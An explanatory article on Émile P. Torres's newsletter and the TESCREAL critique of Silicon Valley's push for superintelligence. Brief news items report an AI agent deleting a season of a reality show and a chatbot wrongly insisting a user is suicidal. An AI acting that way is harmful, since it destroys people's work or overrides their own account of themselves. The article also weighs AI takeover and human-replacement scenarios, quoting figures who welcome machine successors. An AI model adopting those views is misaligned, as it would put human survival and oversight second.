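# Émile P. Torres's newsletter "Realtime Techpocalypse" and its critique of Silicon Valley's beliefs about the future of humanity

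## The newsletter and its author

*Realtime Techpocalypse* is a Substack newsletter that Émile P. Torres has run since July 2025. Torres is a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction and the beliefs of the people racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. In the newsletter, Torres argues that the ASI race grew out of one worldview, which would end the human species even if its plans succeeded. Torres calls such an outlook "pro-extinctionism". They call the worldview itself TESCREAL, an acronym they coined with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

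Readers fund the newsletter through paid subscriptions, though they can also subscribe for free. Reletter's directory entry, *Realtime Techpocalypse Newsletter*, apparently dates from early 2026, when the newsletter was about seven months old. It lists 64 issues, a rate of about two a week, and "only free issues". That label suggests that paying subscribers were then supporting the work rather than buying access to exclusive posts. The pace may have changed since. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) recalled polling readers on how often they wanted posts and on which topics when the newsletter turned one in July 2026.

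The newsletter's motto is "Stop doomscrolling and just read this!", and its posts mostly suit general readers who follow technology news and dislike much of it. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), a long post from November 2026, has a narrower audience. It sets out seven questions that Torres thinks every journalist covering the ASI race or AI safety should be able to answer from memory.

### The vocabulary

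Torres uses a handful of terms constantly, and some of them carry part of the argument.

Eschatology is doctrine about how the present world ends and what follows it. In Christianity it covers the Last Judgement and the life to come. Torres applies the word to a secular programme. In Torres's account, TESCREAL centres on an eschatology in which people build ASI, re-engineer humanity, create or become new species and colonise the universe, until trillions of digital beings live in virtual worlds running on planet-sized computers. The theological word implies that the people it describes see ASI as the goal of history. A person can expect ASI to arrive, and even welcome it, without seeing it that way, so Torres has to show from what the leading figures in AI write and do that they hold this view.

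A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans but radically different from them. The term covers both a person who has uploaded their mind to a computer and a machine that was never a person. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) counts artificial superintelligence (ASI) itself as a form of digital posthumanity. So "posthumans will take our place" might mean that our descendants change themselves by choice or that software displaces everyone alive.

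Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, whether or not those goals are good. AI companies warn that a misaligned ASI would kill everyone, but Torres argues that one aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would probably end the species too. Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay, *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, describes the field of AI safety as assuming that an aligned system would immediately grant every utopian wish, including immortality, while a misaligned one would by default kill every human. Some prominent people in the field believe something close to the claim about misaligned systems, but a researcher can work on alignment without accepting the forecast of utopia.

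"Doomer" is an informal name for someone who thinks ASI is likely to kill everyone unless people stop it or align it. The best-known doomer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer around whom the rationalist community formed. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, usually because they believe the danger is small and the rewards are immense. The two camps are publicly hostile to each other. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), accelerationists have accused doomers of radicalising young people, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote of "an apocalypse cult" whose preachers share the blame for their followers' violence. Torres thinks the quarrel hides how much the two camps have in common, and much of the newsletter depends on that view.

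### From advocate to critic

Torres came to these ideas as a reader of Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who popularised the Singularity, a coming period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls reading *The Singularity Is Near* around 2006 and being mortified. They were most shocked by a line in an earlier Kurzweil book giving a planet like ours a "better than even chance" of surviving its century of rapid computing growth. If the odds of disaster were anywhere near one in two, Torres thought, maybe nobody should develop the technology. They eventually gave up this view because Kurzweil's book convinced them that nothing could stop science and technology, so there was little point in objecting to ASI and posthumans. About ten years later Torres worked as a research assistant on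 Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. They now reject the idea that these developments are inevitable.

By their own account, Torres was an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. Nearly all of their academic research in that decade promoted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They gave talks at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and published dozens of articles defending longtermism. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in Asterisk attacking the acronym, also describes them as a former longtermist philosopher. Torres adds that a 2023 survey ranked them sixth by number of publications among contributors to the literature on existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent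 life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The ranking shows that Torres knows the field, but not whether their reading of it is right.

The doubts began in 2018 with *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who was broadly sympathetic to longtermism. Häggström was uneasy about Bostrom's claim that tiny reductions in existential risk could be worth more than saving billions of lives. In a scenario Torres recounted in Truthdig, Häggström imagined the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is, and Häggström asked whether the president should kill everyone in Germany to stop him.

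The answer depends on whether future people count. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and bombing Germany is monstrous by any measure. If the future could hold, for illustration, a quadrillion people (10^15), the same chance becomes an expected loss of a billion lives. That is more than ten times the population of Germany, so bombing the country would result in fewer expected deaths.

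The sum justifies the act only with a further premise, that the right thing to do is whatever has the best expected outcome. Many people who care about the far future would reject that premise because they think some acts are wrong whatever the total. Torres worried about believers who accept both premises, or politicians who borrow the conclusion. The worry was about what people could use the ideas to justify, and in 2018 nobody had acted on them.

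Just before Christmas 2019, Torres wrote on social media that wide acceptance of longtermism would result in a catastrophe. Two years later they published a long critique in the magazine *Aeon*, and they now prefer to call their target "TESCREALism" rather than "longtermism". Routledge published their most recent book, *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*. In early 2025 they held a visiting postdoctoral post, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025). *Émile P. Torres*, a profile by the research organisation Data & Society, where they are now an affiliate, lists four books, as well as papers in journals including *Synthese* and *Bioethics*.

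Torres read the longtermist literature, went to the conferences and believed the doctrine, so their testimony about what a committed longtermist thought in, say, 2015 deserves weight. But Torres left three years before ChatGPT came out, and now relies on much the same public posts, essays and interviews as any other outside critic to judge what executives and engineers at the AI companies currently believe.

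### What appears in it

Long argumentative essays are the core of the newsletter. They run to several thousand words, and Torres prints the word count under the headline as a sort of warning. *The Media Is Failing Us*, at about 4,300 words, opens with an apology to long-time readers for repeating material, because Torres wanted to gather the whole case in one place. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, published on 3 December 2026, Torres warns that utilitarians at the AI companies may persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which could then serve as a pretext for putting human needs second.

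In other posts, Torres responds to recent events. On 9 November 2026 they went through a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quoting passages and commenting on them. Torres usefully corrected the *Times*'s description of the Singularity as the moment when AI surpasses the human brain, quoting Kurzweil's own, broader definition. The heading "NYT: Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList" is looser. Torres inferred the label from the profile, which by their own summary covers Amodei's involvement in effective altruism and rationalism, and his debt to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

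Torres reuses material from the quick replies in the essays, and the wording can change. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main system. Nine days later Torres reported, accurately, that many people took this to mean ASI should replace our species. In the November essay for journalists, Torres wrote that Musk had claimed humanity is "nothing more than" a bootloader, but those three words come from a hostile comment by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, not from Musk's post. In December Torres was more careful again, writing that Musk now "seems" to share the view that machines should succeed us. Musk's own wording is striking enough, but anyone using the newsletter as a source should check the linked originals.

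The newsletter also publishes round-ups of news and AI mistakes. *Humor and Dread*, from 19 October 2026, is typical in tone. It includes Mark Zuckerberg unconvincingly drinking a Guinness, Musk's new flying car, and the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson facing a hostile panel. Under the heading "AI News and Bloopers", Torres passes on a report that an AI agent in Sweden deleted a whole season of a reality show weeks before its premiere, and a screenshot in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrongly insists that a user is suicidal. Torres offers the collection as something readers might find humorous or interesting, and it should be read that way. The Swedish story came from the newspaper *Aftonbladet* by way of the website *Futurism*. Even if every item is true, readers can't tell from failures picked for being funny how often such failures happen or what current models can do.

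The jokes appear alongside serious assertions. In the item about Claude, Torres remarks that the model almost certainly has no conscious experience. They mark this as an opinion and move on, although the point is important, since a future full of digital beings is a very different prospect if none of them feels anything.

### Essays elsewhere, a book and an institute

Torres was publishing this critique in magazines well before the newsletter existed. The Truthdig essays go back to December 2022, and the 2023 essay already contains the newsletter's picture of a future with posthumans, space colonies and giant computers. In 2023 Torres mainly feared what believers might do to protect their utopia, including violence against AI researchers and military strikes that risked nuclear war. In the November 2026 essay, Torres instead puts the companies' success first among the dangers.

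Torres has continued to write for magazines alongside the newsletter. Their essay "Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity" appeared in 2025 on Tech Policy Press, a site on technology and democracy (contributor page, *Émile P. Torres*). In July 2026, The Nation published their essay on the idea that humans are already merging with AI (author page, *Émile Torres*, 2026). Torres uses the newsletter to point readers to such pieces and to publish work that did not go to magazines. The December post on AI welfare was meant for an outlet, but Torres never made the final edits for its editor and published it on Substack instead. Newsletter readers get the argument sooner than magazine readers do, and with less editing.

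Torres's book on the TESCREAL movement was basically finished in April 2026, but Bloomsbury cannot publish it until spring 2028. Until then, the newsletter is the easiest place to find the current version of Torres's critique.

In October Torres suggested that a new institute might offer another platform for the book. They were in talks with about 15 academics and activists to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute", had a little money to launch it, and were asking readers for more. Three weeks later, after Democrats did well in the US midterm elections, Torres wrote that the institute could try to influence young progressives entering Congress. The institute still had no name, and its website was due "soon". News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a launch.

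### How many people read it

Reletter shows the newsletter's subscriber count only to users who upgrade their accounts. Anyone can see the number of reactions to four posts from the end of 2025, which ranges from 13 to 80. The post with the most reactions is an essay that calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. Most people who read a newsletter never click anything, so readership can't be estimated from these numbers.

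Torres also thinks the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming outlandish, is moving towards the TESCREAL concept. They cite home-made magazines explaining the worldview that have turned up in Seattle, though this is evidence from only one city. They also cite an *Economist* article on effective altruism as the century's biggest idea, but complain that its writers failed to make the connections.

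There is better evidence for the reach of Torres and the acronym than for the reach of the newsletter. Torres reports that the Tech Policy Press essay was the site's twelfth most-read article of 2025. The writer Cal Newport interviewed Torres in autumn 2026, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, in an X post with more than 31,000 views, credited them with having "long warned" of what Musk's bootloader post seemed to say. Asterisk, which attacks the concept, concedes that it is beginning to go mainstream. Nobody has measured how many of the people who now use the acronym got it from *Realtime Techpocalypse*, and how many from the magazines, podcasts and social media where Torres had been using it for two years before the newsletter began.

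## TESCREAL: one movement or a loose label?

Torres coined the acronym to make a paper readable. In late 2022 Gebru, who founded the DAIR research institute, began working with Torres on why so many companies wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. Torres recalls in the post *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that words like "singularitarianism" made early drafts practically unreadable. With the acronym, they could write "Bostrom is a TESCREAList" instead of listing the movements he had passed through. The journal *First Monday* published their article, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in 2024.

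### The seven ideologies

An online guide to the paper by Globaia gives dates and leading figures for each of the seven:

- Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to re-engineer themselves until they become posthuman. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and a movement formed in the late 1980s.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of that movement, and a libertarian one. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Extropians wanted intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit, and trusted free markets over governments to get there.
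- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will soon bring about the Singularity. Kurzweil expects it in 2045. Yudkowsky once predicted 2025.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, comes from *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He wrote that humans would merge with machines, upload their minds, spread to the stars and eventually re-engineer spacetime.
- Rationalism here has nothing to do with Descartes. It is the community around LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to correct the biases in their own reasoning. Many of them decided that the best use of a well-trained mind was to work on AI.
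- Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited money and time. It began with global poverty, and the Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011.
- Longtermism, the concern for the far future that Torres once defended, grew up inside effective altruism. Bostrom estimated that this future could hold 10^58 digital people.

Ozy Brennan, who attacked the acronym in Asterisk, describes rationalism and effective altruism as communities and the others as beliefs. The difference matters because people can join a community without sharing its most common opinions. The acronym also counts some beliefs twice, since Torres wrote in 2023 that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are "just variations of transhumanism", which has its own letter.

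### The charge of descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres put their most serious charge in the paper's subtitle, "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they trace the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety, an argument that doesn't depend on the historical claim.

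The genealogy starts with Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after he popularised "transhumanism". Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose to improve themselves without state coercion. They also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people will outbreed more intelligent ones, though he went on to play down the danger. In the 1990s he also sent the Extropian mailing list an email containing a racist claim about intelligence, for which he apologised after Torres found it.

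*Against TESCREALISM*, a Substack post, dismisses the argument from ancestry as a genetic fallacy, since having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make anyone a eugenicist. That seems right about Huxley, but it doesn't answer the email or the 2002 list, which a living founder of the movement wrote. This kind of evidence is far stronger for some of the seven ideologies than for others. Under the "lineage" of cosmism, Globaia cites only Goertzel's aim of building a "transhuman AGI". Under longtermism, it cites Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind", which is chilling but has nothing to do with heredity.

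### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres has defined TESCREALists in different ways. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), they first define a TESCREAList as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of its ideologies. The second definition is much broader, and might include a person who reads LessWrong and gives to a charity that effective altruists recommend.

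*Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* uses a stricter definition, under which a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, a belief Torres calls a "posthuman eschatology". Torres adds that Gebru may interpret the term differently.

In a November 2026 essay, Torres told journalists to think of TESCREAL as a name for "the dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley" and as a record of where that worldview came from. People can absorb a worldview without knowing its name, so in this sense someone can hold TESCREAL views without having read Goertzel or joined anything. Readers may still picture a movement with members. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), an article in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, describes a movement to which many of the Valley's elites adhere, and Torres encourages that picture by writing of "the TESCREAL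 movement" in the same essay for journalists.

Torres's case that the label explains the AI race needs three premises:

1. The seven ideologies share people and a history.
2. They share one goal, a posthuman civilisation spread through space.
3. This goal, and not profit, started the race to build ASI.

The label TESCREAL describes a creed if its seven ideologies share a goal, and a social scene if they share only people and a history. A shared creed would explain the AI companies only if it was why their founders started them.

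### The same people

The personal connections are well documented. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all took part in the Extropian movement. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel to work at his Singularity Institute and founded the Singularity Summit conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

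Effective altruism fits least well. Torres says it emerged from rationalism, then adds in a footnote that both came directly out of transhumanism. As evidence, Torres cites the fact that Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, had written a paper with Bostrom defending transhumanism and taken a job at Bostrom's institute before the movement began. This shows one founder's sympathies, but Ord also founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty, a project that makes sense without any belief in posthumans.

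Torres refers journalists to another newsletter post, *What If TESCREAL Is a Conspiracy?*, for the ties between AI companies and the movement. The title recalls *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, in which Eli Sennesh and James Hughes suggested that the concept was a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that the concept is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced a worldview, and that Sennesh and Hughes judged it from a handful of social media posts, before Torres and Gebru had published anything on it. The reply is fair as far as it goes, because describing who worked for whom and who read what doesn't require alleging a plot.

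Hughes's politics are also a problem for the label. He has argued for years for a social-democratic transhumanism in which everyone gets access to enhancement, while Torres puts a "libertarian version of transhumanism" at the core of the bundle. Either Hughes falls outside the bundle, in which case wanting posthumans isn't enough to belong to it, or the bundle doesn't require libertarianism.

### The same goal

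To show that the seven ideologies share a goal, Torres invents a Silicon Valley party with 17 guests, each based on a real person. Bostrom's stand-in wants ASI to help people upload their minds. Thiel's would rather be immortal in a biological body. A guest based on the writer Daniel Faggella wants a "worthy successor" that replaces us and picks its own values. The guests quarrel, but Torres says they agree that we should build ASI (some say later rather than now), that conscious posthumans should colonise the universe, and that the result will be a utopia if all goes well.

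The astrophysicist Adam Becker noticed something similar, an "ideology of technological salvation" among tech investors and executives, and Torres says he wrote about it before coming across their work. Brennan also concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who disagree about almost everything to do with AI policy, both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to decide how it goes, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

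Brennan objects that Torres conflates the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. An effective altruist can be convinced that advanced AI is dangerous and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Torres replies that they have never said all TESCREALists are the same, and attributes the dispute to the "narcissism of small differences". They ask readers to imagine a six-by-four-foot map of ideologies on a wall. Up close, the seven TESCREAL ideologies sit in distinct places, but from across the room they merge into one cluster, with Torres and Gebru more than five feet away from it.

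The map addresses the objection that the seven doctrines differ, but not Brennan's objection, which is about whether a given person holds them. The party can't show how common the worldview is, because Torres chose the guests. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't use the word for the same reason nobody calls themselves a "round-Earther". If not using the word counts as agreement, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim. One reader, commenting on the post, guessed that 5 to 10% of adults in Silicon Valley are transhumanists in Torres's sense, and under 20% of tech employees. That is a guess, but Torres offers no survey either. Brennan notes that many people working on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

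*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on what people mean by AGI, also warns that some critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. It argues that people disagree about AGI because they disagree about values. Two founders who both say "AGI" may therefore have different goals.

Another commenter on Torres's post asked why "transhumanism" wouldn't be enough. It is a real word that people already understand, and it covers what Torres objects to. Torres's best answer is that "TESCREAL" preserves the history. But the label also includes people who don't share the transhumanist goal.

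### Three hard cases

An effective altruist who gives only to malaria charities has no posthuman eschatology, so by Torres's stricter test they are not a TESCREAList, and Torres says that some effective altruists don't count. Torres still includes "EA" in the acronym. The main reasons Torres gives are that nobody can understand longtermism without effective altruism, and that people in Silicon Valley often say "EA" when they mean longtermism. That may justify including the letters in a history of these ideas, but as a label for people, the acronym also covers the malaria donor. By Torres's own account, Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they see as "deeply problematic" and dangerous.

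Gil Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, despises effective altruism and leads a movement called effective accelerationism, which has no letter of its own in the acronym. If Torres reports his views correctly, he easily meets Torres's test, because he wants ASI as soon as possible and doesn't mind whether it adopts human values, provided it is conscious and spreads beyond Earth. The label is useful here because it identifies an aim he shares with people he mocks. An accelerationist who only wanted cheaper energy and faster drug discovery would not meet the test.

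Yudkowsky is the hardest to classify. He wants all work towards ASI shut down, and Brennan describes the pause Yudkowsky wants as indefinite. But Torres points out that he doesn't oppose ASI itself. In Torres's account, he wants it built as soon as someone solves alignment, and hopes it will then turn people into digital posthumans and fill the universe with them, so he is a TESCREAList by the stricter test.

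Torres calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Verdon "identical twins" apart from one significant difference, Yudkowsky's insistence on an ASI with our values. This undersells the difference, which leads Yudkowsky to demand that the research stop and Verdon to demand that it speed up. An official deciding whether to license a data centre would learn very little from hearing that both are TESCREALists.

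### Where the AI companies came from

Torres writes that every major AI company in the ASI race "*directly emerged* out of the TESCREAL movement", and that their founders started them to realise a techno-utopian vision rather than to make a profit. The 2024 paper made a milder claim. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the paper, describes the ideology as motivating "much of" the pursuit of AGI.

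The history of DeepMind, founded in 2010, supports Torres's argument fairly well. Its co-founder Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "AGI", which Goertzel made popular. Torres credits the Singularity Summit with helping the company get early money from Thiel. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, later co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit backed by Musk, Altman and Thiel. Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Altman knew Yudkowsky, and Torres cites the *New York Times* describing Altman as a "product" of the effective altruist and rationalist communities. But Altman has questioned the "branding" of longtermism, according to Truthdig.

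The strongest case is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. The November 2026 *Times* profile of its head, Dario Amodei, which Torres discussed in the newsletter, begins at Princeton in 2007. Amodei had just read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and was telling a friend that the Singularity could come within their lifetimes. This was 14 years before he had an AI company to sell shares in, so commercial hype can't explain what he said. As evidence that he also wants the posthuman future, Torres cites an essay in which, by their account, Amodei predicts that ASI could let people upload their minds within three to eight years. A prediction is weaker evidence than a stated wish, but it is still some evidence when it comes from the head of a company trying to build the technology.

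Meta does not fit. It started in 2004 as a social network and set up an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, whom *Unsocial Intelligence* lists among the sceptics of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg made superintelligence a company goal only in 2025, when his rivals were well ahead. The Chinese companies do not fit either. Alibaba began as an online marketplace in 1999, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he is aiming for AGI, which suggests that people can come to hold that ambition by other routes. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* Torres traces the origins of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic but does not mention Meta or any Chinese company.

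So "every major AI company" is wrong if Meta and the Chinese laboratories count as major. The narrower claim that people from these circles started the race, and that larger firms joined once it looked winnable, still holds. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres comes closer to this claim, naming DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and arguing that the race emerged from the movement.

Torres also says that nobody can tell the story of the race without all seven ideologies, but the dates make that doubtful for its beginning. Goertzel published his manifesto in the year DeepMind opened. The Centre for Effective Altruism came a year later, and Globaia dates longtermism to the late 2010s. Torres could correctly reply that Bostrom had made the core longtermist argument in 2003. Even so, transhumanism, the Singularity and Yudkowsky's circle account for nearly all of the ideologies' influence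 on DeepMind's founding, and effective altruism matters mainly for what came later, especially Anthropic.

Profit became a significant factor much earlier than Torres says. They place the change after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Torres's account in Truthdig fits these dates better. There they wrote that the profit motive drives Microsoft and Google, and that the ideology is the other, equally important part of the explanation.

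## Would a successful superintelligence also end humanity?

Most warnings about ASI concern what happens if alignment fails. Torres's central argument is that our species would also die out if alignment succeeded. It runs like this:

1. An existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, is anything that stops us from reaching a posthuman civilisation.
2. People who work to prevent such catastrophes are therefore protecting that civilisation, and value our species mainly as the way to get there.
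3. An ASI aligned with their aims would create posthumans, or turn some of us into them.
4. Posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources we consume, so we would die out.
5. A misaligned ASI would kill everyone, so humanity ends either way.

Torres could be wrong about what safety researchers want and still be right about how posthumans would treat us, or the reverse.

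### Bostrom's definition and Torres's paraphrase

In the second answer of the essay for journalists, Torres writes that an existential risk is essentially "any event that would prevent us from establishing a cosmic posthuman utopia". Bostrom's definition covers both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Torres leaves out annihilation and takes "potential" to mean a posthuman utopia. Under Bostrom's definition, killing everyone is an existential catastrophe regardless of what those people would have gone on to do. Someone who thinks our potential lies in another million years of ordinary human life can also accept the definition without wanting a posthuman future.

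The paraphrase is close to Bostrom's own view, though. His 2002 paper has a category called "crunches", in which human life continues but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. Humanity could live comfortably for a million years in its present form and still fall into this category. The term "Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers machines, so *Homo sapiens* could vanish without an existential catastrophe if good enough successors carried on.

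Other people use the term more loosely or ask about human extinction directly. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey that asked 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, a question they could answer without an opinion about posthumans. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

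In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) extends the argument to the word "alignment", which they say traditionally meant that the ASI brings about the TESCREAL utopia. By that standard, an ASI that obeyed its makers and cured malaria but left everyone human would be misaligned. Probably few engineers use the word this way, though Torres limits the claim to the field "as traditionally conceived".

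We also can't tell from a definition what the people who use it fear. A person can hope for posthumans and still mainly dread the death of their children. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Torres attacks, says that the companies' lack of a plan "could easily get us all killed", which sounds like an ordinary fear of death.

Caring about people now alive doesn't guarantee caution, however. Bostrom's recent paper on the best time to build superintelligence considers only existing people. He concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking, because those people will otherwise die of old age. Häggström, whose book first gave Torres doubts, writes that the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares.

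### What "extinction" covers

Our species could disappear and leave nothing behind, as it might after an asteroid strike. It could give way to successors. People could choose to change themselves until nobody of the old kind remained. Or humans could live on, perhaps very comfortably, in a world run by machines.

Torres names the first two in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, their October 2025 Truthdig review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "Terminal extinction" is the death of our species, and "final extinction" is the death of our species without any posthuman descendants. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction, and that they count posthumans as part of "humanity" when they say they want to save it.

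People who welcome successors also disagree about what those successors should be. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that journalists have started writing about "AI successionists", who want independent machines to take over from us, but have overlooked the others who welcome successors. Torres says most TESCREALists want posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves, and many strongly object to handing the world to independent machines. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of replacement is best.

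Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Vox that he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out people. Torres also counts Altman and Amodei as pro-extinctionists, while granting that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres concedes that many of the people they have in mind would "vehemently reject" the label. For these people, the label rests on Torres's prediction that their plans would lead to human extinction. A minister who builds a motorway knows that people will die on it, but nobody calls her pro-death. Torres could fairly answer that she would deserve the name if everyone who used the road were certain to die, so whether the label is fair depends largely on how certain the prediction is.

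Torres doesn't think choice settles the matter either, at least for uploading. Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that an uploaded mind wouldn't be you, because anyone could copy the file and run one copy in France and another in China, and one self can't be in two places. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If he is right, a species that chose to upload itself would kill itself by mistake. But the copying argument shows at most that you can't survive as two people. Some philosophers hold that you would survive as long as there was only one copy, and Torres's example doesn't refute that view.

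### Would posthumans keep us around?

Torres calls the hope that humans and posthumans could live side by side the "coexistence view". They argue against it at length in another post, "A Pro-Human Manifesto", and briefly in the post on successionism. Torres doubts that posthumans would keep us once they did all the science, work and politics, because we would then "serve no purpose while taking up space and wasting resources".

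One argument that humanity would survive is that sparing us would require very little sacrifice. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation could leave us our sunlight and harvest almost all the rest. Yudkowsky gave the standard rejoinder in a 2024 essay on LessWrong: a billionaire doesn't hand you $77 merely because it is a tiny share of his fortune, and an ASI that cared nothing for us wouldn't spare us the sunlight. But an aligned ASI, or a posthuman with some faint affection for its ancestors, would need to care only a little to spare us. People look after nature reserves and ageing parents without needing anything in return.

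Torres also doubts that anyone could control a system that keeps rewriting itself. The review quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares lasting AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, that is a strong reason never to build ASI. But his comparison is a reason to expect alignment to fail, so it doesn't show what would happen if alignment succeeded.

Torres's argument that a successful superintelligence would also end humanity requires humans to disappear while the ASI does what its makers intended. The December post on AI welfare suggests that this could happen gradually, as concern for supposedly conscious AI pushed human needs aside. Biological minds would shrink from under 1% of the world's intelligence, a share Musk has predicted, to zero. This is easier to imagine than an extermination, because nobody would have to decide to kill anyone. But it still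 requires makers who don't mind humans disappearing, since an ASI instructed to protect humans would presumably detect their decline.

Some longtermists want to avoid committing to any such future yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends slowing the rapid self-improvement of AI, delaying decisions about space, and making new forms of global government explicitly temporary. These measures leave open the possibility of replacing humanity but don't aim for it.

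### Thiel, Musk, Alexander and "AI 2040"

Torres returns often to Peter Thiel's June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know and remarked that the question contained many others. Asked again whether it should survive, he said "Yes". Torres prints the exchange in full. Douthat had just mentioned successor species and the merging of minds with machines, so Thiel, who hopes to become immortal, had some reason to wonder whether he would still count as human. Thiel went on to say that he wanted people to be able to transform their hearts, minds and bodies, but that he would rather keep his own body than become a computer program. Torres recognises that this voluntary enhancement differs from uploading, yet also writes that transhumanists like Thiel "apparently"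 want a new species to rule the world, which goes well beyond the quoted answers.

Musk has moved further. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped we were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. By October 2026, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for a biological bootloader. Between those two statements, Torres recounts, he ended his friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page over Page's enthusiasm for digital life. He also fired Michael Druggan, an employee of his AI company, who had written that if a worthy artificial superintelligence killed us for our atoms, we should "accept that fate".

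Marcus reads Musk's new post as a concession that machines will replace us, because "bootloaders exist to be replaced". But Musk didn't say what should happen to the humans, and the metaphor fits disempowerment better than extinction, because a bootloader stays on the disk after it hands over control.

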